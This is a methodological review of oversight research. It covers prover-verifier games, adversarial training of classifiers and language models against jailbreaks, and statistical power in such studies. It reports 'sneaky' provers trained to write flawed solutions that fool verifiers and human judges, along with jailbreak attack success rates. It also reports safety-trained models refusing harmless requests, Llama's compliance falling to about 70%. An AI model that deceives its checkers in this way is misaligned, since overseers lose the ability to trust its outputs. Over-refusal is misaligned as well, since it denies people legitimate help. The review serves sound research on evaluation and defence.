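The game is meant to produce legible solutions, meaning ones that a person can check. Kirchner and colleagues found that when they rewarded a prover only for correct answers, its accuracy rose, but people judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately.

In the main human experiment, 75 contractors had 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was valid. The researchers excluded four of them for doing no better than chance, which slightly raises the average accuracy. They collected 15,983 judgements. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and wrong solutions from every version of the prover, so differences in skill between contractors have little effect on comparisons between versions.

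If the judgements were spread evenly over eight versions, each version would have about 2,000. At 75% accuracy, the standard error would be about one point for each version's score and about 1.4 points for the difference between two versions. Few oversight studies have measured human accuracy so precisely. But this precision applies only to the eight saved models. More judgements of them would not show whether another training run would produce equally legible solutions.

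Over the rounds, people became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, these solutions were about as legible as the starting model's and much more often correct. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) says the training "made the text easier for humans to evaluate", which is true compared with the early rounds or with a prover trained only for correctness, but not compared with the model before training.

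Length may account for part of the difference. The prover trained only for correctness began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew until they hit the maximum length. A person with 45 seconds to check a long solution will struggle even if every line is clear. Training a prover for correctness with a length limit would show how much of the benefit requires a verifier.

The evidence about sneaky solutions is much weaker. According to the abstract, people became less accurate at judging them as training went on, which would mean that flaws that fool a small model also fool people. This result comes from an earlier pilot with ten judges, which Kirchner and colleagues call potentially flawed. The judges saw the rounds in order over a month, so any change in the judges is confounded with the change in the prover.

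Practice can't explain a decline, because it should have made the judges better, as it did in Parrish and colleagues' reading experiment. Fatigue could explain it, and so could a growing willingness to accept solutions. If most of the sneaky solutions were wrong, a judge who accepted more of them would be wrong more often. The main experiment avoided this problem by randomising which solutions each person saw, but it included none from the sneaky prover.

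The same pilot also produced a result on solutions written for a verifier as large as the prover and a null result for the reward that ignores roles. The pilot used ten judges and a fixed order, so the null result doesn't show that the roles are necessary for legibility.

### The best of four seeds

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced the game in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. The prover always argues for the same answer, whether or not it is correct, and the verifier tries to find the correct answer. The researchers compared eight versions of the game, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players see the problem.

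If the prover must commit to a strategy first, it does best by sending messages that carry no information, since the verifier would use any information against it. If the verifier commits first, before it sees the problem, the stable outcomes are exactly the reliable ones, in which an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim (completeness) and no prover can convince it of a false one (soundness).

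This theorem describes the outcome perfect players would reach, which real training may never reach. In their experiments, Anil and colleagues updated the two networks in turn instead of solving the verifier-first game, which takes a lot of computation. Updating in turn can also settle on outcomes in which the verifier ignores the prover.

In one experiment, the verifier had to determine the colour of a small plus sign in an image but could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the sign's location. Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and optimised messages to fool it. The verifier still had a precision of 0.99, meaning 99% of its "yes" verdicts were right. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover had a precision of zero.

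That score comes from the best of four seeds, at the best point in training, because the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout. If only 30% of runs worked, the best of four would still be a success 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). On a simpler task, Anil and colleagues trained until precision and recall both reached 1, then reported those scores. These experiments show that a robust verifier can emerge, but they give little evidence of how often one does.

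Results here also depended on the training setup. Anil and colleagues found it crucial to use the Adam optimiser, large batches and wide networks. Updating the verifier five times for each prover update made training more consistent on the simpler task. Pretraining the prover for a while helped on the plus-sign task, but pretraining it to convergence hurt.

### Ten seeds and a changed training scheme

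In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) proved that the link between stable outcomes and reliable verification depends on restrictive assumptions about the players' strategies. They also compared several games on the same tasks: the original single-message game, debate, and new games in which the verifier can question one or two provers over several turns.

The language-model experiment used programming problems, each with one correct program and one into which GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug. GPT-4o was the prover model and GPT-4o-mini the verifier. Both trained for eight rounds by expert iteration, imitating their own successful transcripts. Every game produced a modestly more accurate verifier than training the verifier alone. The games with questioning did best, with gains of about 11%.

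Hammond and Adam-Day then noticed that debate and the verifier trained alone both rejected too many programs. The training scheme made this worse, because the verifier learned only from transcripts in which its verdict was right. For example, if half of the programs are correct and the verifier accepts 30% of the correct ones and 10% of the buggy ones, three-quarters of the transcripts it learns from end in rejection. Debate may add to the problem because one side only has to allege one bug, while the other has to defend the whole program.

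In a "stabilised" version of the training, Hammond and Adam-Day replaced the verifier's verdict with the true one in a share of the transcripts that fell steadily from 80% to zero. They measured worst-case performance by giving the verifier ten attempts at each program and counting the programs on which it failed every time. Random guessing would fail all ten attempts on only about one program in 1,000, so the measure picks out consistent mistakes. A verifier that rejected everything would fail every time on half of the programs.

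Worst-case performance improved in every game, and debate did particularly well. Average accuracy rose slightly in some games and fell slightly in others, but it rose substantially for the verifier trained alone, the baseline for the original gains. Part of the apparent benefit of interaction had therefore come from a training scheme that lowered the baseline's accuracy.

The amount of data could also change the conclusion. In a second task, a small verifier network had to decide, with a prover's help, whether two graphs have the same structure. Its accuracy jumped when the training set reached 10,000 graph pairs, the size used in the main experiment, so a team with fewer pairs might have reported that the method failed.

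### One standard deviation is not a confidence interval

Hammond and Adam-Day state that their error bars show one standard deviation across ten seeds. That makes their study the best documented of these, although the error bars are still easy to misread and the appendix repeats the number of training seeds only for the graph task.

A standard deviation describes the spread between runs and doesn't shrink as runs are added, but a confidence interval for the average narrows. If s is the standard deviation and n the number of runs, the 95% interval is the average ± t × s/√n, where t is 2.26 for ten runs and 4.30 for three. The table gives this interval and the smallest significant difference between two averages as multiples of s, assuming that results are normally distributed and equally variable under both protocols.

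| Runs per protocol | 95% interval for one average | Smallest significant difference between two averages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | ± 2.5 s | 2.3 s |
| 5 | ± 1.2 s | 1.5 s |
| 10 | ± 0.7 s | 0.9 s |
| 20 | ± 0.5 s | 0.6 s |

Error bars that show a standard deviation of three points are ±3 regardless of the number of runs. With ten runs, they are wider than the 95% interval, which is ±2.1. Two games whose averages differ by three points would then have heavily overlapping bars even though the difference would be statistically significant. With three runs, the 95% interval is ±7.5, so the same bars would make the result look far more certain than it is.

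Plotting all ten results would be more informative than either kind of bar, since neither can show that eight runs succeeded and two collapsed.

### The legibility tax

Kirchner and colleagues found that their helpful prover was less accurate than a prover trained only for correctness, a loss they call the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the original accuracies at about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the prover trained only for correctness.

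The size of the legibility tax depends on when training stops. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared its weights with the sneaky prover. The prover trained only for correctness became less legible as its accuracy rose, so stopping its training earlier would have produced clearer but somewhat less accurate solutions. Kirchner and colleagues mention stopping early but know of no principled way to choose the stopping point.

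Kim and Lee repeated the game with much smaller models, using Llama-2-7B as the prover and Qwen2-1.5B as the verifier. They also tested a "decoupled" system, in which a solver trains only for correctness and a second model, the translator, then learns to rewrite the solver's solutions in a form the verifier can check. The scores are for 1,024 test problems.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
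| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
| Prover from the ordinary game | 22.3% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |

The gap between the solver and the ordinary game is 34.7 points, with an uncertainty of about ±4 points from the choice of test problems. Kim and Lee don't report the number of seeds. Even if the standard deviation between runs were five points, the gap would be more than four standard errors, so ordinary seed variation is unlikely to explain it, though a collapsed run might.

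The result is a partial replication because it confirms that the game lowers the prover's accuracy, but not by how much. The original prover lost about a quarter of the accuracy that training for correctness alone achieved, while Kim and Lee's lost 61%. Kim and Lee changed the training algorithm, the verifier's loss, the reward's scaling and the prompts, and they gave the sneaky prover the correct answer. Their verifier had about a fifth as many parameters as the prover. If parameter counts are a fair guide, that ratio is between those at which the original game worked and the one-to-one ratio at which it didn't.

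Kim and Lee stopped the ordinary game in round 4, when the sneaky prover had not caught up with the helpful one after eight passes through the data. In earlier rounds, the helpful prover's accuracy began to fall after some number of steps. If the 22.3% comes from the end of round 4, an earlier version of the same prover might have scored higher.

The gap could also come from a missing reasoning step. The ordinary prover had to write its checkable solution straight away, while the translator was given a complete solution to work from. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could be another main cause of the tax. A fair comparison would let the ordinary prover reason in private first and show the verifier only the final solution. If its accuracy then approached 57%, the tax would come mostly from making the model solve and explain at the same time. The tax might also be smaller for a larger model,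 since it can solve grade-school problems with little written reasoning.

The translator's high accuracy is expected, because its prompt contains the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it, which the translator did 99.8% of the time. The translator should be evaluated on whether its solutions are easier to check, but Kim and Lee ran no experiment with human judges.

Kim and Lee's printed example gives some reason to doubt their view that shorter solutions are a sign of progress. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem asks for the total. After eight rounds, the honest translator calculates today's figure as 126 and then gives the answer as 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator also calculates 126 but gives that as the answer. A reader can tell which of them is right only by doing the missing addition. One example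 can't settle the matter, but the solutions may have become shorter by leaving out what a checker needs.

The human benefit that Kirchner and colleagues reported has therefore been shown only in their own training run. A useful replication would train the game and a correctness-only prover with several seeds each, let both reason privately, and give people solutions, including sneaky ones, from every run in random order. Even three runs of each would show whether legibility varies more between the two methods than between seeds.

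## Adversarial training

Kirchner and colleagues used adversarial training to make their verifier more robust to sneaky provers. This kind of training aims for good behaviour in the worst case. Accuracy on randomly chosen inputs doesn't measure that, so evaluators have to search for failures. The result depends on how hard they search as well as on the training run.

### Robust accuracy and the strength of the search

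Much of the early work used image classifiers. The tester may alter a picture slightly, within a fixed limit, and tries to make the classifier mislabel it. If x is a picture, y its correct label, f the classifier and Δ the set of permitted alterations, adversarial training tries to solve

min over the weights of Σ max over δ in Δ of loss(f(x + δ), y)

The inner maximization is meant to find the worst permitted alteration of each picture, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights to keep the loss low even under that alteration. There are far too many alterations to try them all, so training and testing both rely on a search that tries only some.

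True robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier labels correctly under every permitted alteration. Measured robust accuracy is the share for which a particular search finds no failure. The measured share includes all the pictures in the true share, plus any whose failures the search missed, so a weak search can only make the classifier look more robust than it is.

This argument assumes that every counted failure is real. That is easy to ensure for images with known labels. In tests of language models, though, a judge decides which responses are harmful, and a judge that flags harmless responses can make a model look worse than it is.

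Running more seeds doesn't correct a weak search. Suppose a method's true robust accuracy is 40%, and the search finds a failure for three-quarters of the 60% of pictures that are vulnerable. The measured robust accuracy would be 55%. With ten runs and a between-run standard deviation of one point, the 95% interval is about 54.3% to 55.7%. A hundred runs would narrow the interval, but it would still be centered near 55% instead of 40%.

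The error doesn't necessarily cancel in a comparison either, because a search may work better against one method than another. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) tested a way of easing the attacks used in training, which raised accuracy on unaltered pictures from 82.5% to about 86%. Under one search, it seemed to lower robust accuracy by less than a point. Under a stronger search, the drop was 1.9 to 2.6 points. Published defences have often looked weaker once testers adapted their attacks to them.

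### Early stopping and weight decay in image classifiers

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that a basic form of adversarial training produced less robust models if it went on too long. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% soon after the learning rate first dropped, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training.

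TRADES, a newer method, had a published robust accuracy of 56.6%, apparently a large improvement. Its code stopped training one pass through the data after lowering the learning rate. When Rice and colleagues let TRADES run to the end, its accuracy fell to 49.4%. The basic method reached 57.7% when they stopped it early and tested it with the same type of network and the same search as TRADES. They concluded that early stopping could match the gains of virtually all recent improvements to the basic method.

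Their own version of the search was slightly more effective. It lowered the basic method's score from 57.7% to 56.8% and TRADES's score from 56.6% to 55.0%, with no change to either model.

Like Kenton and colleagues, the researchers had chosen the best point in training using the same data on which they reported results. To check how much this mattered, they used 1,000 separate pictures to choose the stopping point for a smaller network, which lowered the result by only 0.2 points.

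Pang and colleagues then found another difference between the methods. Rice and colleagues had used a weight decay of 0.0005, while TRADES used 0.0002. Weight decay pulls a network's weights slightly towards zero during training, and papers rarely discuss its value. Pang and colleagues trained both methods with both values and measured robust accuracy with the stronger search:

| Weight decay | Basic method | TRADES |
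|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.0005 | 52.2% | 53.8% |

The basic method with the higher weight decay beats TRADES with the lower one by 1.3 points, much as in the earlier comparison. When both use the same weight decay, TRADES leads by 2.2 or 1.6 points, depending on the value. Early stopping had accounted for most of TRADES's advantage, and unequal weight decay may have hidden the rest. However, the scores include no measure of variation between runs, so a lead of about two points could be partly luck.

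Weight decay itself has a much larger effect. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0005 increased the basic method's robust accuracy from 46.4% to 52.2%, while accuracy on unaltered images changed by only 0.2 points. A team tuning for ordinary accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the better value. Pang and colleagues listed the settings of 21 published methods and found three different weight decays, batch sizes from 32 to 256, and 30 to 300 passes through the data. Many of the measured differences between those methods could therefore be due to their settings. Pang and colleagues caution that their preferred values may not carry over to other datasets.

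### A filter for injurious text

Often no program can tell whether a text input has made a model fail, so people have to search for failures. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a classifier to filter a story-writing model's output, rejecting any sentence that introduced a physical injury. Contractors then looked for such sentences that the classifier accepted, and the team retrained it on what they found.

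The main measure of success was how long a contractor took to find a new failure, with or without a software tool built for the purpose. The ranges are 95% intervals.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

The main test, with the tool, ran for 14 days and was well designed. Contractors received a random classifier each day without knowing which one, and everyone spent at least three days on each classifier. Differences in skill between contractors therefore can't easily explain the doubling.

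It is harder to tell how well the result would generalize to other testers. Ziegler and colleagues don't say how many people attacked the final classifiers. More than 100 people labelled text for the project, but 25 of them supplied over 95% of the labels. If a tester's chance of success were the same every minute, an interval of 31 to 67 minutes would imply only about 26 failures. The same person probably found several of them, which would make the sample clustered.

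Each classifier was also the best of 25 training runs, one for each combination of five seeds and five learning rates. The team selected every classifier this way, so the selection doesn't obviously favour adversarial training. But the test compares one selected classifier with another, so it doesn't show how much the time to failure would vary if the team repeated the whole process.

The filter was already very reliable on ordinary text. It missed two of 2,447 injurious sentences before adversarial training and two afterwards. Two misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 0.01% to 0.3%, so a real improvement could easily have gone undetected. Detecting a halving of the miss rate would take a test set more than 20 times as large.

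The strength of the search also affected these results. Most failures the contractors found were indirect, such as a hint that a character had died in the past. But one of the researchers attacked the final classifier for about an hour and got it to accept a sentence in which a character's heart explodes. The contractors' average of 26 minutes is therefore weak evidence of how long a more skilled or differently motivated tester would need to find a serious failure.

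Four months after the paper, Ziegler reassessed the project in an online post, *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). The team now thought its original announcement had been too positive and regretted giving a misleading impression. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on random text or eliminated blatant failures, and a team member had found another blatant failure in about 40 minutes. Ziegler suspected that much of the measured gain came from the classifier learning to recognise telltale signs of the contractors' examples, which would not protect it against other kinds of failure. The team had retrained the classifier only once while collecting examples with the tool, so contractors could keep using the same simple tactics.

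Poor choices in this project could also explain the results, so Ziegler didn't conclude that adversarial training fails. These testers did take twice as long to find a failure, but it was a mistake to treat that as evidence of robustness in general.

### Language models trained against a learning attacker

Recent studies replace the human testers with a model that learns to attack while the defender learns to resist, so each player keeps changing the other's task. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), a single model plays both roles. It rewrites a request as the attacker, then responds to it as the defender. A separate classifier labels the response as harmful or not. Some requests are harmless, and the defender loses reward for refusing them.

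Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches an equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, the defender's response to every prompt is safe according to the reward model. They acknowledge that training may not reach an equilibrium. The practical evidence comes from five models. On WildGuardTest, the four that already had safety training gave 33% to 60% fewer harmful responses to disguised requests than before. The fifth, whose safety training had been removed, improved even more.

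Those figures don't show whether the learning attacker was responsible, so Liu and colleagues trained the same models against a fixed set of requests. The table gives the change in the rate of harmful responses, in percentage points, when a learning attacker replaced the fixed set. Negative numbers mean that training against the learning attacker led to a lower rate of harmful responses.

| Test | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
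|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | −11.6 | −7.7 | −13.3 | −4.5 |
| WildGuardTest | −5.5 | −2.3 | −4.2 | −0.8 |
| HarmBench | −1.5 | +0.2 | −2.0 | +0.7 |
| DAN | +0.2 | +0.8 | +0.2 | +0.9 |

The benefit appears in all four models on two of the tests, but it is mixed on HarmBench and absent on DAN. It is largest on WildJailbreak, which also supplied the starting requests for training. WildJailbreak had the most failures to begin with, so there was also more room to improve.

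The results also depend on whether the models train on examples of ordinary conversation, as all the models in the table did. Without those examples, the learning attacker reduced harmful responses on HarmBench for all four models. On DAN, it reduced them by 6 to 8 points for the three Qwen models, while Llama got 5 points worse. But the Qwen models then scored much lower on following ordinary instructions.

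Liu and colleagues averaged three runs for their training curves and for a comparison of two safety classifiers on Qwen 7B. Their main results have no error bars, although the Qwen 7B scores match those three-run averages. If the standard deviation between runs is even one point, most of the differences in the table's last two rows could be due to chance.

The trained Qwen models were also tested against three automated attackers that had played no part in training. Successful attacks fell by 9% to 51% compared with the original models. The smallest reduction comes from a test with only 50 harmful requests, where successes against Qwen 7B fell from 44 to 40. Even if only four requests changed outcome, all in the defender's favour, an exact test would give p = 0.125. Because the comparison was with the original models, these tests don't show whether training against a learning attacker protects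 better against unfamiliar attacks than training against a fixed set of attacks.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trained the attacker and defender as separate models and measured the effect of removing one part of the method at a time. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses for Qwen 7B.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
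|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Judge scores responses one at a time instead of in pairs | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
| No averaging of weights over recent updates | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

Training the attacker helped most on WildJailbreak, which again supplied the training requests, and hardly at all on HarmBench. How the judge compared responses and whether weights were averaged both had larger effects on every test. A team that left out the averaging could have concluded that the approach barely works. Paulus and colleagues don't give the number of runs in their main text, so the smaller differences are hard to interpret.

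The full method also held up against three attacks not used in training, with both Qwen 7B and Llama 8B. The success rates of two of them fell from 42–49% to 7–13%. The third still succeeded about a quarter of the time, but it doesn't produce readable text, and the training was designed for attacks that do.

How much training increased refusals of harmless requests depended on the base model. After training, Qwen complied with 94.4% of harmless requests worded to look harmful, down from 100%. Llama's compliance fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, so part of its apparent safety came from refusing too much.

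Other groups vary the setup. *MAGIC* (2026) trains the attacker and defender in turns, keeping one fixed while the other learns. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) also trains the evaluator, so scores from different stages of training may not be comparable unless a fixed judge repeats the test. *CHASE* (2026) reports a 43.2% lower average harm score on five attacks held out from training, and no successful attacks on some simpler tests. Zero successes in 100 independent attempts would still be compatible with a success rate of about 3% for that attack, and would not measure the success rate of stronger ones. *CHASE* also found more refusals of harmless requests involving fiction and role-play. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) argues that the gains from training both sides together tend to level off and transfer poorly to other models.

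### The same models tested by two teams

Paulus and colleagues also retested Liu and colleagues' method, which gives a rare chance to compare measurements from different teams. Both teams ran the same automated attack on Qwen 7B with requests from HarmBench:

| | Before training | After Liu and colleagues' training |
|---|---|---|
| Measured by Liu and colleagues | 30.5% | 18.5% |
| Measured by Paulus and colleagues | 45.0% | 37.2% |

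The untrained model is the same in both rows, yet its scores differ by 14.5 points, more than the improvement either team measured. Training seeds can't explain this, since neither team had trained the model yet. The difference must come from the test, such as the attack's settings, the judge or the choice of requests. Both teams found an improvement, but the attack's success rate fell by 39% of its starting value for one team and 17% for the other.

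For Llama 8B, Paulus and colleagues trained their own copy with Liu and colleagues' public code. It complied with only 72.8% of the harmless requests worded to look harmful, compared with the 93.6% Liu and colleagues reported. This time the two teams' scores for the untrained model were almost identical, at 98.8% and 98.4%, so a difference in the test is a less likely explanation. The copy may have been trained with different options, since compliance also varied among Liu and colleagues' own variants. It was 85.2% without the examples of ordinary conversation and 52.8% when the model also had no private reasoning step. Paulus and colleagues may also have used an earlier version of the code, or the run may have been unlucky.

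## How many runs, questions and judges a study needs

Most training experiments in scalable oversight used one to four runs per method. Whether that is enough depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect relative to the spread between runs. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%.

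### Runs per method

Let B be the standard deviation between runs, Δ the true difference between two methods and n the number of runs of each. The measured difference has a standard error of B√(2/n). At the usual 5% level, it counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For 80% of studies to pass that threshold, the true difference must lie another 0.84 standard errors above it. So Δ must equal 2.8 × B√(2/n), which gives

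n = 2 × 2.8² × (B/Δ)², or about 16 × (B/Δ)²

This assumes that B is known. A study that estimates B from its own runs needs slightly more runs. It needs 17 per method when the difference equals the standard deviation and six when the difference is twice the standard deviation. The table includes this correction and assumes normally distributed results.

| Standard deviation between runs | To detect 2 points | 3 points | 5 points | 10 points |
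|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 points | 37 | 17 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 points | 100 | 45 | 17 | 6 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs. In *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) gets almost the same bottom row without the correction and concludes that most published gains of about two points would not pass such a calculation. A study that tests five differences and divides the 5% significance level among them needs about 23 × (B/Δ)² runs instead of 16 × (B/Δ)².

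Reducing the spread between runs helps as much as adding runs. In one of Verma's experiments, training with weights compressed to four bits had about a third of the usual standard deviation, which cut the required runs from 56 to six or seven. But a less variable setup isn't automatically a fair substitute. Verma had earlier concluded from one seed that four-bit training matched 16-bit training in quality, and later retracted that claim.

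### Pilots that underestimate the spread

The formula requires a value for B, and a pilot study is a poor source for one. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, compared two versions of the algorithm DDPG on HalfCheetah. With five runs of each, one version scored 1,382 higher, but a t-test gave p = 0.1. Using the pilot's standard deviations, they calculated that a test with five runs of each would miss a difference of this size 51% of the time, and one with ten runs 19% of the time. With ten runs of each, the difference was significant (p = 0.0037).

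Those miss rates are for a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would miss the difference about 64% of the time with five runs and would need 13 runs for 80% power. The calculation also treats the pilot's difference as the true one. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) advises against computing power from a single observed result, because that result may be far from the true difference, and recommends using a range of plausible differences.

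A five-run pilot can easily underestimate the standard deviation by 40%. In an example from Colas and colleagues, a team that makes this error plans seven runs per method when it needs 17, which gives it slightly less than an even chance of detecting the difference. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, more than most oversight studies have in total. Studies that can't do that many can instead use the earlier planning values for language models, three points or, to be cautious, five.

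They also tested the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed runs. When they compared groups of five runs of the same algorithm, the bootstrap gave a significant difference about 10% of the time instead of the expected 5%. They advise against using it with fewer than 20 runs.

### What three or four runs can show

The number of runs limits how small a permutation test's p-value can be. With three debate runs and three baseline runs, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, because only one of the 20 ways to label the runs puts all three debate runs above all three baseline runs. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10.

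With four runs per method, there are 70 ways to divide the eight runs into two groups of four. If every debate run beats every baseline run, the one-sided p is therefore 1/70 (0.014) and the two-sided p is 0.029. Four runs per method is the smallest equal design in which this test can reach two-sided significance at the 0.05 level, and it does so only with this complete separation. If runs are paired by seed, five pairs that all favour debate give a two-sided p of 0.063, and six give 0.031.

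A t-test can give a much lower p-value than a permutation test on the same data. *MLToolBench* trained a 35-billion-parameter model with two reinforcement-learning methods, three times each. On unfamiliar tasks, one method succeeded 42%, 43% and 44% of the time and the other 47%, 48% and 49%. The permutation test gives a two-sided p of 0.10, while a t-test gives 0.004. The t-test's p-value is lower because it assumes that results follow a bell curve, which three runs per method can't confirm.

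Three runs can also agree by luck. *CRAX* (2026) ran 20 seeds on each of eight simulated-robot tasks. For two of the tasks, it reports a wider confidence interval with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to agree and the next 17 differed from them.

Claims about reliability need the most runs. Mao and colleagues point out that zero successes in eight runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 37%. By the same arithmetic, it takes 29 runs without a collapse to rule out a collapse rate of 10% with 95% confidence.

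### Questions and human verdicts

For verdicts that are either right or wrong, the standard deviation follows from the accuracy. If p₁ and p₂ are the true accuracies under two protocols, the number of independent verdicts needed for each is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

By this formula, telling 60% from 70% requires a sample of 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 350, per protocol. The largest recent experiment with human judges had samples of 92 for debate and 80 for consultancy.

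Pairing the protocols on the same questions reduces the number needed, because questions on which both verdicts are right or both are wrong add no noise to the difference. Detecting the same ten-point gap takes about 155 questions if the verdicts differ on 20% of them, and about 310 if they differ on 40%. A person can't judge a question afresh after seeing it once, so different people should judge it under each protocol, and every judge should work under both protocols on different questions.

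Collecting several verdicts from each judge increases the number of verdicts a study needs. If each judge gives eight verdicts and these correlate at 0.1, the design effect is 1.7, which raises the requirement from 350 verdicts per protocol to about 600, or 75 judges. Even with unlimited verdicts from each judge, the study would need about 35 judges per protocol, because at this correlation one judge's verdicts provide at most as much information as ten independent ones.

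The same limit applies to questions. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), an experiment on models that edit code, repeated each of its 36 tasks 13 times. The design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, depending on the model and the measure, so the 468 comparisons carried only as much information as 38 to 195 independent ones. The smallest difference in correctness that the experiment could reliably detect ranged from three to 21 points, depending on the model.

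Additional training runs don't make up for a shortage of questions either. Reveron-Fonseca would need 21 paired seeds to estimate the gap between two agents to within five points on a fixed set of test maps. A claim about maps in general would need 178 paired seeds, because the choice of 64 test maps contributes so much of the uncertainty.

Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference between two finished models takes 969 questions, and suggests at least 1,000 for new tests. The calculation uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference, but the correlation of 0.5 that Miller assumes gives 1/12, which lowers the answer to about 730. The calculation also assumes that the models' scores contain no sampling noise. With one right-or-wrong answer per question and difficulty spread evenly, the study needs about 3,600 questions. Averaging four answers to each question reduces that to about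 1,450.

When a design has several kinds of repetition, power is easier to estimate by simulation than with a formula. Card and colleagues suggest writing a short program that generates thousands of artificial datasets, assuming a certain effect and a certain amount of variation between judges and between items. The program applies the planned test to each dataset and counts how often the result is significant and in the right direction. They used this method to assess a common design for rating generated text, in which three people each rate 100 items. With typical variation, the design had less than 80% power unless the true difference was at least a fifth of the rating scale.

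To show that debate helps judges in general, a study also needs to sample model pairings. If debate's advantage varies as much as it did across Elasky and colleagues' eight pairings (a standard deviation of 6.8 points), detecting an average advantage of five points would take about 17 unrelated pairings, even with unlimited questions for each.

### Dividing $6,000 between runs and questions

Debate training can be cheap enough to repeat. One of the LoRA runs on MATH problems described earlier trained a 30-billion-parameter debater for 100 steps and cost about $250. Suppose a team has $6,000 to compare debate with single-model training, and that writing and checking each new test question costs $2. Testing a trained model costs a fraction of a cent per debate, so the team can ignore that cost.

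With R runs per method, Q questions and one answer per run to each question,

variance of the difference = 2B²/R + W²/Q + 2S²/(RQ)

W is the spread in one method's advantage across questions, and S is again the spread between repeated answers to the same question. The table uses B = 3 points and the values from Miller's simple case, corrected as above (W² = 833 and S² = 1,667). Every row costs $6,000.

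| Runs per method | Questions | Standard error of the difference | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,750 | 4.4 points | No test possible |
| 3 | 2,250 | 2.6 | About 10 points |
| 6 | 1,500 | 2.0 | About 6 |
| 8 | 1,000 | 1.9 | About 5.5 |
| 10 | 500 | 2.0 | About 6 |
| 11 | 250 | 2.5 | About 7 |

The best design has eight runs per method and 1,000 questions, though anything from six to ten runs is nearly as good. The design in the first row allows no test because B can't be estimated from single runs. If a suitable set of several thousand questions already exists, the whole budget can go to training. Twelve runs per method could then detect a difference of about four points. Detecting a three-point difference takes 17 runs per method, or $8,500.

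Human judges shift the balance. Suppose that the team pays people $5 for each verdict on a run's output, and that verdicts are independent with a variance of 2,500 (the value for an accuracy of 50%). The best number of verdicts per run is then

√[(2,500 / B²) × (cost of a run / cost of a verdict)] = √[(2,500 / 9) × (250 / 5)]

or about 118. Each run costs $250 to train and $590 to judge, so $6,000 pays for only three runs per method.

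### Low power and the published record

Low power also makes the significant results less trustworthy. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gives a formula for the share of them that are true. If O is the number of real effects for every non-existent one among the ideas that researchers test,

share true = (power × O) / (power × O + significance level)

Suppose researchers test 100 ideas for improving oversight, of which 20 work, so the odds that an idea works (O) are 20 to 80, or 0.25. With 80% power, they detect 16 of the 20. At the 5% level, they also get four false positives from the other 80, so 80% of the significant results are true. With 20% power, they detect four real effects and still get four false positives, so only half of the significant results are true.

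The formula can account for bias, such as trying several prompts or checkpoints and reporting the best. If bias turns 10% of otherwise non-significant results into positive findings, the share of positive findings that are true falls from 80% to 59% at high power and from 50% to 33% at low power.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in a reply with the same main title, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, object that the model severely understates the evidence a study can provide. The formula treats a p-value of 0.00001 like one of 0.049, although the first is far stronger evidence. It also assumes that every effect is either real or absent, while most changes to a training method probably have some effect, however small. The model is better for comparing ways of running a field than for estimating how many of its findings are false.

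Replication makes reported findings much more likely to be true. If two independent studies with 20% power must both find an effect, the share of true findings in the example rises from 50% to 80%, but only one in 25 real effects is detected by both studies. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) argue in *Most Published Research Findings Are False* that even a little replication helps a lot. They also cite a survey of genetic associations in which only six of the 166 studied at least three times replicated consistently.

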